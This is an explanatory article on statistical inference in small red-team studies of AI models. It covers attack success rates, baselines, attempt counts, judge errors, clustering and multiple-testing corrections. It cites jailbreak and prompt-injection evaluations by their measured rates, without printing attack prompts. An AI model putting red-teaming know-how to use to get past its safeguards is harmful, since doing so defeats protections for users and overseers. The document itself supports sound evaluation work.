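# Statistical inference and selective reporting in small red-team studies of AI

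## Success rates, significance tests and shrinkage in a small red-team study

Red-teaming an AI system means trying to make it misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The name comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The testers can be people typing into a chat window or programs that write and revise prompts on their own. Of the 228 published exercises and methods reviewed in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 38 were manual and 190 were automated.

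Much red-teaming needs no statistics. One clear example is enough to show that a model can give a certain kind of dangerous answer, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this sort of red-teaming an "existence proof" in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Statistics are needed when a team uses a number, nearly always the attack success rate, to claim that one attack works better than another or that this year's model is safer than last year's.

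The attack success rate is the share of requests (sometimes of attempts) that a judge marks as successes. A request is a harmful task to put to the model, an attempt is one query to the model for a given request, and the judge is the person, rule or second model that decides whether a response counts as a success. Judging can change the rate considerably. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty participants produced 82 attacks, which averaged about seven conversational turns each. The evaluation classed 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attacks count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

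Some requests succeed without an attack, and the share that do is the baseline rate. This rate can be large. Chouldechova and colleagues cite one evaluation of 160 requests with baselines from 31% to 52%, depending on the model. They argue that these baselines were high partly because many of the requests were not really harmful. An attack with a 50% success rate adds 48 percentage points to a baseline of 2%, but only 5 to a baseline of 45%.

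Readers usually care about the true rate, which is the success rate the same procedure would show over unlimited new requests of the same kind, more than about the particular requests in the study. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the observed rate as an estimate of this underlying probability, which cannot be measured directly. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 makes the same distinction for ordinary AI benchmarks, between a model's score on the test questions and its score across the wider universe of similar questions. The true rate also depends on the whole procedure, not only the model. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that changing the judge or the sampling protocol changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

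### Why the samples are small

Feffer and colleagues launched 22,500 automated attacks for a single paper, but many studies use only a few dozen requests, mostly because of cost.

Expert time is expensive. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a test of filters that guard a model against misuse, the researchers recruited outside testers through a bug-bounty programme with payments of up to $15,000 per report. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on ten target questions, so even a very large effort can leave very few requests over which to count successes. The follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), raised the maximum payout to between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. The effort required is also rising, at least for the best-defended models. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes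 two leading systems released six months apart, the later of which took an expert about 40 times as much effort to break in the area of biological misuse.

Automated attacks can require a lot of computation. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that one widely used attack, at its default settings, needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the neural network) for every request. Academic groups therefore test on part of a dataset, and Beyer and colleagues list published evaluations on 40, 50 and 100 requests. They grant that a noisy result on a few requests can still serve as a proof of concept, but they object that papers rarely report any measure of the noise, so readers can't tell whether two methods really differ.

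### Twelve attacks, twenty requests each

A hypothetical study illustrates the noise in measured success rates. A team testing one model knows from a large run of plain requests that the baseline success rate is 10%. It then tries twelve attacks, each on 20 independent requests, with one attempt per request. Attack A succeeds on 6 of its 20 requests (30%), and Attack B succeeds on 18 of 20 (90%).

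A's true success rate is 20%, which the team doesn't know and can't look up. A is a real attack, twice as effective as simply asking, but it looked three times as effective in the study even though nobody cheated or miscounted.

The mathematics is that of a weighted coin. If each request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* requests is

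P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* requests succeed. Statisticians call this the binomial distribution. For 20 requests it gives the following spread, for a worthless attack that only matches the baseline and for an attack with A's true rate.

| Successes out of 20 | Observed rate | Chance if the true rate is 10% | Chance if the true rate is 20% |
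|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 5% | 27.0% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 28.5% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 15% | 19.0% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| 5 | 25% | 3.2% | 17.5% |
| 6 | 30% | 0.9% | 10.9% |
| 7 or more | 35% and up | 0.2% | 8.7% |

An attack with a true success rate of 20% scores exactly 20% in only about one study in five. It scores 30% or higher, as A did, in another fifth of studies. In roughly another fifth, it succeeds on two requests or fewer and would look no better than asking plainly. A worthless attack gets 4 or more successes about 13% of the time. The two columns overlap so much that a score of 3 out of 20 is about as likely from the worthless attack as from the real one.

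The standard deviation of the observed success rate is a rough measure of its spread. It equals the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true success rate and *n* is the number of requests. For an attack that succeeds 20% of the time, tested on 20 requests, it is 8.9 percentage points. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the standard deviation takes four times as many requests, and reducing it to 2 points takes 400 requests, which is not feasible for a team whose experts need days per request.

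The same arithmetic also works in reverse, from the count to the true rates that could plausibly have produced it. The usual result is a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of studies. For A's 6 out of 20, the standard exact method gives 12% to 54%. The lower end is the true rate at which 6 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 6 or fewer would be equally rare. B's interval is 68% to 99%, so its 90% is uncertain too, but B is a strong attack anywhere in that range. For a larger test with 75 successes out of 150, Beyer and colleagues give a range of 41.7% to 58.3%. The same observed rate from 10 out of 20 gives 27% to 73%.

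All this assumes that requests are independent, but in real studies they often aren't. When twenty people write 82 attacks, attacks by the same person reflect the same skill and habits, so the 82 results carry less information than 82 independent results would. The same is true of twenty requests that are rewordings of five.

### Testing and shrinking

One of two broad ways to deal with a count like A's is to ask whether chance alone could explain it. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the attack were no better than the baseline. For A it is 1.1%, the sum of the bottom two rows of the 10% column. A team declares a finding if the p-value is below a significance threshold that it picked in advance, commonly 0.05. That threshold became common after Ronald Fisher suggested it as a convenient cut-off in the 1920s.

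A threshold can also miss an attack that works. A study's power is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. Kaur makes adequate power the first condition of any safety evaluation, meaning that the sample has to be big enough to tell the signal from the noise. Small red-team studies tend to have low power. When power is low, the real effects a study does detect also tend to look bigger than they are, which is called the winner's curse.

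The other approach starts with a prior, a distribution that states which true rates are plausible before the data come in. Updating the prior on the data gives the posterior. In the simplest case, Kaur multiplies the odds before the test by how much likelier the result is under one hypothesis than under the other, which gives the odds afterwards. Suppose the team thinks that one attack in ten has a true rate of 20% and the other nine do nothing beyond the baseline. Six successes out of 20 are 12.3 times as likely from the 20% attack as from one of the others. The odds that A is real therefore rise from 1 to 9 before the test to 12.3 to 9 after it, a probability of about 58%, even though A easily passes the usual significance threshold. The chance that A does nothing beyond the baseline is about 42%, though people often misread its p-value of 1.1% as that chance.

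In practice a true rate can be anything from 0 to 100%, and the posterior becomes a whole distribution with an average. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), a paper on tracking how reliably an AI agent's skills work, has the standard formula for that average:

estimated rate = (a + S) / (a + b + n)

Here *S* is the number of successes, *n* is the number of trials, and *a* and *b* are the numbers of imaginary successes and failures that represent the prior. With a prior of one success in ten imaginary requests, A's estimate falls from 30% to 7 out of 30, or 23%. This adjustment, called shrinkage, moves an observed rate toward what the prior or similar attacks suggest, and moves it further when there are few data. With 200 real requests and 60 successes, the same prior would lower the estimate only from 30% to 29%.

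Shrinkage reduces noise but adds some bias toward the prior, and *Bayesian-Agent* states that the prior does not guarantee improvement. Much depends on where the prior comes from. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which applies the method to language-model benchmarks, allows either a prior based on earlier evidence or a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible. Even the uniform prior would pull A's estimate toward 50%, because it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, raising the estimate to 32%.

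### Where selection enters

The team tried twelve attacks and will report the ones that did well, but so far we have treated A as if it were the only one tried.

Benjamini (2020), in *Selective Inference*, defines the problem as focusing the statistics on findings that turned out to be interesting only after someone had looked at the data. Doing so weakens the usual guarantees of any statistical method, including both confidence intervals and p-values. The effect is large even with twelve attacks. If all twelve had a true success rate of 10%, the same as the baseline, and their results were independent, the best of them would still score 4 out of 20 or higher in 82% of studies. A write-up that led with that attack would report at least double the baseline rate, even though its count was accurate.

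This selection within a study can be open, as when a paper prints all twelve rates in a table and puts the best one in the abstract, or hidden, as when it leaves out nine of the attacks without saying so. Benjamini considers the open kind just as dangerous, because authors seldom adjust for it. His example is a 1995 paper on prostate cancer that looked at more than 100 foods and named tomatoes, tomato sauce and pizza in its abstract, all with p-values under 0.05. Researchers tend to correct for selection when they search through thousands of candidates, but to ignore it when there are only dozens or, as with these attacks, twelve.

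Selection also happens between a study and its readers. A team whose attacks all score near the baseline may never write up the work, and a conference may reject it if they do, so published attack success rates come disproportionately from studies whose attacks worked well. Most readers then remember only the abstract, which adds another round of selection. Someone who reads A's 30% in a paper usually doesn't know how many other attacks were tried, or how many other teams ran similar studies.

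B is in the example because its result would survive nearly any of these checks. An attack with a true rate of 20% would score 18 or more out of 20 in only about one of every 30 billion sets of 20 attempts, so picking among twelve attacks can't plausibly explain B's score. A method that treated every high score as luck would throw B out along with the flukes. A is harder to judge because its effect is real but its measured rate is too high. The team has only the 6 out of 20, the baseline and the other eleven scores to decide how much of A's 30% to believe.

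## Deciding what the success rate should measure

Before testing or shrinking Attack A's 30% success rate, the team has to decide what claim the rate will support, whether its denominator is requests or attempts, and who judges whether a response is a success. Published studies make these choices differently, often without stating them, and the choices can change a rate much more than chance does in a sample of twenty.

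### When one success is enough

The claim that a model can produce a certain dangerous output (an existence claim) needs only one success, as long as the success is real and the team can reproduce it. Kaur calculates that if the procedure for confirming a finding raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 1/ε. With a 1% false-alarm probability, the odds rise by a factor of 100, however many failures came before the success.

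Selective reporting doesn't undermine an existence claim, which says only that an attack can succeed, not how often. A team that tries twelve attacks can support such a claim by publishing the one output that worked, provided the output counts as a success. An automatic judge's flag is poor evidence that it does. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and had people rate them. The people rated 1,437 of them harmful, about 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and not harmful). A person should therefore read the output before anyone publishes an existence claim.

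For Attack A, an existence claim would add almost nothing, because at the 10% baseline rate about two of the twenty requests would have succeeded without an attack. The interesting claim is that A works more often than plain asking. That is a claim about rates, so it needs inference from a sample.

### One attempt or many

Most attack success rates count requests, and there are two common ways to do it. A study can give each request one attempt. Or it can give each request K attempts and count the request as a success if any of them works. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

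1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, 10% for ten, 40% for fifty and 63% for a hundred, even though the attack is equally weak throughout. Either rate can be the right one to report. The rate over many attempts better describes the threat from an attacker with a script, who will keep trying, while the rate per attempt measures how effective each query is. Comparing one kind of rate with the other is misleading.

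Chouldechova and colleagues found an uneven comparison in a well-known 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for a new attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an established one, GCG, on the same model. The new attack collected 392 responses to each request (eight under each of 49 model settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got a single response per request. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts would be 98%, so we can't tell from the gap between 89% and 31% which attack is better.

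They then reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, drawing 49 responses to each request under each setting. The success rate per attempt stayed near 20% in almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt. It also raised the chance for many others from practically zero to slightly above it, which makes at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely. Most of the apparent gain from changing the settings came from counting a request as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded.

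Repeating a plain request many times can succeed almost as often as a sophisticated attack. The evaluation of 160 requests with the high baselines tested 17 attacks with about 50 attempts per request, but gave the plain requests only one attempt each. When Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the plain requests 50 attempts, at a high temperature, the baseline for the smaller Llama 2 rose from 31% to 83%. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88%, with a margin of error of 4 points, and most of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the remaining five-point gap may be real or may come from the judges. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump at an ordinary temperature. None of its 50 plain requests succeeded against Llama 2 with one response each, but with 100 responses each, the strictest of its three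 judges counted half of them as successes.

The baseline has to get as many attempts as the attack. Suppose the team in the running example had given each attack five attempts per request but kept its one-attempt baseline of 10%. If every request had the same 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, an attack that had no effect would succeed on 41% of requests and look four times as good as plain asking.

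The number of attempts can also change which attack looks better. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini using 159 harmful requests from the public test set HarmBench. The ADV-LLM attack beat the text augmentation attack at one attempt per request but did worse at fifteen. A ranking of attacks therefore needs a stated number of attempts, K, and preferably a curve over several values of K.

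### Why the simple formula overshoots

Some AI developers now publish rates at several attempt counts, so we can check the formula. The figures below concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads. They come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's account of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety document Anthropic published with the model), and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column applies the formula to the one-attempt rate.

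| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which predicts the success rate over k attempts from the single-attempt rate p, gives too high a figure because it assumes that every request is equally easy. The error can be large when there are many attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of single attempts. If every request has a 20% chance of being broken on each attempt, ten attempts will break about 89% of the requests. If one request in five always succeeds and the rest never do, ten attempts will break only 20%, and more attempts won't raise that figure. A study with one attempt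 per request can't distinguish between these two cases.

Feng and colleagues build this variation into their model. Each request has its own success probability, and attempts are independent only once the request is known. The probabilities follow a distribution described by two numbers, *a* and *b*, which play the same role as the imaginary successes and failures in a prior. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

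Putting each request's observed rate into the formula gave estimates that were off by 12 points on average. A request with a true success probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. When that happens, the formula gives a zero probability of success for any number of attempts, although 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time.

Success rates can sometimes be compared even when the attempt counts differ. Attackers given one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while attackers given fifteen against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time. Extra attempts can't lower a success rate, so the mismatch favoured Sol, and Sol still had the higher rate. But readers often can't find out how many attempts a rate is based on. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in 2026 and found that Anthropic's,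 for Claude Opus 4.8, gave prompt-injection rates at several attempt counts, while OpenAI's, for GPT-5.5, gave a single score.

### How much repeated attempts are worth

Suppose the team wants a better estimate for Attack A but has no money for new requests. It could make ten attempts on each of the twenty requests, but it would be a mistake to treat the 200 results as independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a paper on how models pick up bad behaviour in training, explains that responses to one prompt share its difficulty, its topic and its influence on the model, so their scores are correlated.

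Statisticians call such a group of related results a cluster and measure the resemblance within it by the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It runs from 0, when attempts on the same request are no more alike than attempts on different ones, to 1, when every attempt on a request gives the same result. Kaur gives the standard correction. With *m* attempts per request, divide the total number of attempts by

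1 + (m − 1) × ρ

and the result is the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent results that would carry the same information. In the model that Feng and colleagues use, ρ equals 1/(a + b + 1). They report that common attacks often have *a* below 1 and *b* below 2, which puts ρ above 0.25. Here is what ρ = 0.25 does to an attack with a true rate of 20%, tested on twenty requests.

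| Attempts per request | Total attempts | Effective sample | Standard deviation | Standard deviation if the attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 8.9 points | 8.9 points |
| 10 | 200 | 62 | 5.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 2,000 | 78 | 4.5 points | 0.9 points |

However many times the team tries its twenty requests, the effective sample size cannot exceed 80, which is the number of requests divided by ρ. Trying eighty requests once each would give at least as much precision. Ten attempts per request are still worth having, since they cut the standard deviation of the success rate from 8.9 points to 5.1, but reporting it as 2.8 would be wrong because that figure treats all 200 attempts as independent.

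Whether this ceiling matters depends on what the team is estimating. If the claim is only about these twenty requests, enough attempts will give a precise answer. If it is about new requests of the same kind, as a true rate is, more attempts don't remove the error from which twenty the team happened to pick. The two targets need different estimation methods, according to NIST, and evaluators who simply average the scores may not say which one they mean. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends regression models that estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variation comes from the questions.

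A simpler remedy is to calculate a success rate for each request and treat those twenty rates as the data. The team can also use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data at random many times and measuring how much the result varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, redraws whole clusters, so all the attempts on a request are drawn together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) instead uses a formula, the clustered standard error. This formula treats each cluster as a single observation when the attempts within it always agree, and reduces to the ordinary calculation when they are uncorrelated.

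Different requests can form clusters too. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) points out that writers of adversarial test sets often build a category's prompts step by step around the same vulnerability. Counting identifiers doesn't reveal this. In the persona paper, one set of 195 test items contained 75 separate prompts after the researchers grouped paraphrases and repeats.

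The same problem is worse with human testers. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial. An independent repeat would mean starting again with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over. In the running example, the team should therefore finish developing Attack A before using any of the twenty requests. If a tester adjusts the attack after each request, the twenty results belong to a single campaign, and no formula in this section can make them twenty independent trials.

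Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2 that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Kaur computes a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for that per-prompt rate. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. The card didn't give the number of bad responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

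### When the judge is wrong

So far every success has been a real one. Real judges make mistakes in both directions, and two numbers describe them. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it marks as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect on the expected result:

expected observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

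If an attack has a true success rate of 10% and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, real successes contribute 0.9 × 10% = 9 percentage points to the reported rate, and failures contribute 0.1 × 90% = 9 points. The study will report 18% on average, and half of its reported successes will be false. When real successes are rare, the false positive rate affects the reported rate far more than the true positive rate does, because there are so many failures to misjudge. With this judge, even an attack that never works would score 10% on average.

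If the team knows both error rates, it can estimate the true rate by subtracting the FPR from the observed rate and dividing by the TPR minus the FPR. Here that is (18 − 10)/0.8, which gives the true 10%. Dividing by 0.8 also makes the random error a quarter larger. The correction needs error rates measured on the kind of output that the attack produces.

That requirement is hard to meet because a judge's errors can change from one model or attack to the next. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet one system scores 60% and the other 46%. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second, would produce these scores. The paper also cites a real case in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's ways of refusing as harmful, an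 error that was rare with other models.

The same problem could affect Attack A. Suppose people checked the baseline run by hand, so its 10% success rate is correct, but the automatic judge alone graded the attack's responses, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. An attack that did nothing would then score 6 or more out of 20 in about 14% of studies, compared with the 1.1% that the team calculated as its p-value.

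Repeated attempts also increase false positives. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 39.5% of requests when each is tried 50 times. Nguyen and colleagues give this as a hypothetical, but Schwinn and colleagues found something similar in practice. In one of their comparisons, an attack labelled Best-of-N, which can use up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest success rate according to the judge. After they multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed, Best-of-N had the lowest.

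### How much the choice of judge matters

The largest discrepancy comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who ran eight attacks on 50 requests against three small open-weight models. For an attack family labelled low-resource languages, they got three success rates:

- 96.0% (144 of 150 cases) from a keyword check that counts any response without a standard refusal phrase
- 62.7% (94 of 150) from a classifier trained on human preferences
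- 2.7% (4 of 150) from a language model that follows a written rubric and asks whether the answer is specific and convincing

The attack family ranked first of the eight by the keyword check and the classifier, but last by the rubric. When the researchers read the 50 responses that the classifier's scorer had selected for one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help anyone do harm.

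The rubric was more lenient than the classifier on another attack, DeepInception, which scored 37.3% with the rubric and 0% with the classifier, so the rubric isn't simply stricter than the other judges. Nobody has checked the rubric judge against human labels in this setting, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim to know which judge is right. Their result shows that the ranking depends on the choice of judge, which many readers would take for a technical detail.

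Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, isolated the effect of the judge more cleanly. They had a second judge rescore responses already scored by the judges in Garak, a widely used program that automatically tests models for vulnerabilities. The second judge disagreed with Garak's on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. The researchers estimated that this makes a reported success rate uncertain by up to 33% in either direction.

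Even a single judge can give different verdicts on the same output. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) used two automatic judges to assess four attacks on five models, and counted a success only if the judge returned "harmful" ten times in a row. In all 11 combinations they tried, this lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop vanished when the judge's temperature was set to zero, which suggests that randomness in the judging caused it. One comparison used only ten requests, so one changed verdict moved the rate by 10 points, and repeating the attack with different random seeds moved the rate for one combination by as much as 50 points.

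The paper's conclusion that single judging overstates success by 12 to 24 points is a little too strong, because requiring ten unanimous verdicts is a stricter definition of success that also excludes real successes. A judge that recognises a truly harmful response 90% of the time on each independent look will do so ten times running only 35% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either, since a judge can be consistently wrong. The paper's appendix also shows how easy it is to count clustered results as independent. It computes confidence intervals from 5,000 results, which come from five runs on each of 1,000 prompts.

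Schwinn and colleagues made the most thorough check of automatic judges against human opinion. On 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, four judges did little better than chance. One scored 45% on some outputs of a small Llama model. Agreement between judges didn't help much, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The researchers released two datasets in response. ReliableBench keeps the 41 of 100 requests on which the judges did best, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses that at most one judge got right.

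In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), by contrast, judges held up well under stress tests on HarmBench, the source of the requests that Schwinn and colleagues used. The way Schwinn and colleagues chose their responses may explain part of the difference. People labelled only responses that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Their "coin flip" therefore describes accuracy on the doubtful cases, and accuracy over all responses is probably much higher. The result still matters for reported success rates, because the flagged responses are the ones counted as successes. Labelling only flagged responses also can't reveal successes that the first judge missed.

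ReliableBench leaves out the requests that are hard to judge. This makes the success rate more accurate for the remaining 41, but those 41 may not represent the harms that the team cares about. A small study can instead have people read every response. Twelve attacks on twenty requests produce 240 responses, and two people can each label all of them in a few days without knowing which attack produced which response. They will disagree about some, which will help the team find where its definition of success is vague.

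If the team skips this step, the later statistics won't make up for it. Suppose it tests an attack with a true success rate of 10% on 2,000 independent requests, using the judge that turns 10% into 18%. The 95% interval will run from about 16% to 20%, which excludes the true rate, and a test against the hand-checked baseline of 10% will wrongly show a difference, with a tiny p-value. Shrinkage toward similar attacks won't help, because the same judge has inflated their rates too. Intervals, tests and shrinkage account for chance variation, but the extra eight points come from the judge's bias.

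## Testing a success rate against a significance threshold

Suppose the team has made those choices for Attack A. Each request got one attempt, and two people read all 20 responses and agreed that 6 were successes. The team can test that count against the 0.05 threshold, but the test's error rate holds only if the team set up the test before seeing the results.

### Choosing the null rate

The test starts from the null hypothesis that the attack succeeds no more often than some fixed rate, which should be the 10% baseline the team measured. The rate should not be zero, even though a safe model ought to refuse every plain request, because a single success would then count as a finding. With a 10% baseline, an attack that has no effect still gets at least one success in twenty requests 88% of the time.

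A high enough baseline can make a model useless for testing attacks. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) excluded the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B because it failed to refuse about 40% of the plain requests in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The baseline also depends on the judge. When Nguyen and colleagues put 50 plain requests to the small model Vicuna, the success rate was 30% by the keyword check, 24% by the rubric and 4% by the classifier. Six successes in twenty have a p-value of 0.58 against a null rate of 30% and about 0.0001 against 4%. The baseline therefore has to be measured on the same model and by the same judge as the attack's success rate.

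The team measured its baseline on so many plain requests that it can treat 10% as known. If it had tried only 20 plain requests and seen 2 successes, the baseline would be nearly as uncertain as A's rate. Fisher's exact test, which compares two small counts, would then give a one-sided p-value of 0.12 for A's 6 successes in 20 against the baseline's 2 in 20.

Running the attack and the plain request on the same twenty requests allows a paired comparison, usually McNemar's test. The test drops every request on which both succeed or both fail. If the attack makes no difference, each remaining request is equally likely to favour either side, like a coin flip. Say the attack succeeds on six requests and plain asking succeeds on two of the same six. The four remaining requests all favour the attack, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen, for a p-value of 0.06. Five would have been enough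 to fall below 0.05. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), a larger study that tests a defence for AI agents, pooled 1,050 paired attack tasks. The attack succeeded only without the defence in 385 of them, and only with it in 11.

### From a count to a verdict

A's p-value of 0.011 comes from an exact binomial test. If the true success rate is the null rate of 10%, an attack gets 4 or more successes out of 20 in 13.3% of studies and 5 or more in 4.3%. Because successes come in whole numbers, no cutoff gives exactly 5%, so a team using the 0.05 threshold has to require 5 successes, which gives an actual false-positive rate of 4.3%. A's six successes meet that requirement, as do B's eighteen, which have a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶.

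These are one-sided tests, which suit a team that cares only whether an attack beats the baseline. A study of a defence should usually use a two-sided test, because a defence can increase attack success. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried five defences on six open-weight models, and in 11 of the 30 combinations the attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it.

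The error rate of a significance test depends on the whole procedure, including what the team decided beforehand. *A reckless guide to P-values* (Lew, 2019) describes the procedure that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson set out in 1933. The experimenter first chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, then a sample size that keeps the risk of missing a real effect acceptable. Cost, power and the false-alarm rate trade off against one another, and the calculation is sound only if the experimenter fixes the false-alarm rate and sample size before the experiment.

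In the running example, an attack with a true rate of 20% gets 5 or more successes in only 37% of studies, so the team was lucky that A passed. To reach 80% power against such an attack, the team would need to send 78 requests and require at least 13 successes. With twenty requests, only attacks with a true rate of about 31% or more have at least an 80% chance of passing, so a non-significant result here is weak evidence about whether an attack works.

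### Intervals at twenty requests

Many papers report an interval next to the rate, but the textbook formula works poorly for samples this small. It takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assuming that the rate follows a bell curve. For B it gives 77% to 103%. For an attack that fails on all twenty requests, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the team had proved that the attack never works. For A it gives 9.9% to 50.1%, which includes the 10% baseline that the exact test rejects.

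Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations with known true rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the truth. Even with 100 questions, the "95%" intervals from the textbook formula did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson score interval or a simple Bayesian one. For an observed rate *r* on *n* requests, with *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

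(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval runs from 14.5% to 51.9% for A and from 69.9% to 97.2% for B. Its centre is shifted from the observed rate toward 50%, and its limits always stay between 0 and 100%. The exact interval, 12% to 54% for A, is conservative, meaning a little wider than necessary. Either is defensible with twenty requests.

Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals, like those from the textbook formula, contained the true value too rarely in small samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against the bootstrap below 100 items. Even at 100, none of the bootstrap methods Arawjo tested reached 95% coverage on paired success-or-failure data. Resampling whole clusters is still the right approach for repeated attempts, but with only twenty clusters the interval is likely to be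 too narrow.

### Twelve attacks and one threshold

The 4.3% is the chance that a single useless attack passes. If all twelve attacks were useless and their results independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − (1 − 0.043)¹², or 41%. The team can lower this chance by requiring more successes, but it would then miss more attacks that work.

| Successes required out of 20 | Chance that one useless attack passes | Chance that at least one of twelve does | Power if the true rate is 20% | Power if the true rate is 50% |
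|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.3% | 82% | 59% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 41% | 37% | 99% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 13% | 20% | 98% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 3% | 9% | 94% |

The best-known correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twelve tests, 0.05 becomes 0.0042, so an attack needs 7 successes to pass and A no longer does. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5% even if the results aren't independent, which matters because the twelve attacks may well share the same requests. An attack that works half the time still has a 94% chance of passing, but one like A has only a 9% chance. Holm's version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first failure. It is never less powerful than Bonferroni's, but A would still fail, because its p-value of 0.011 is the second smallest, after B's, and exceeds 0.05/11, or 0.0045.

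An easier way to keep power is to run fewer tests. If the team had chosen in advance to test only A and three other attacks, the Bonferroni threshold would have been 0.0125, and A would have met it. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs, tests only ten pairs of systems per dataset, at a threshold of 0.005. Testing all 276 possible pairs would have lowered the threshold to about 0.0002, which differences of one or two percentage points on about 1,000 harmful prompts rarely meet.

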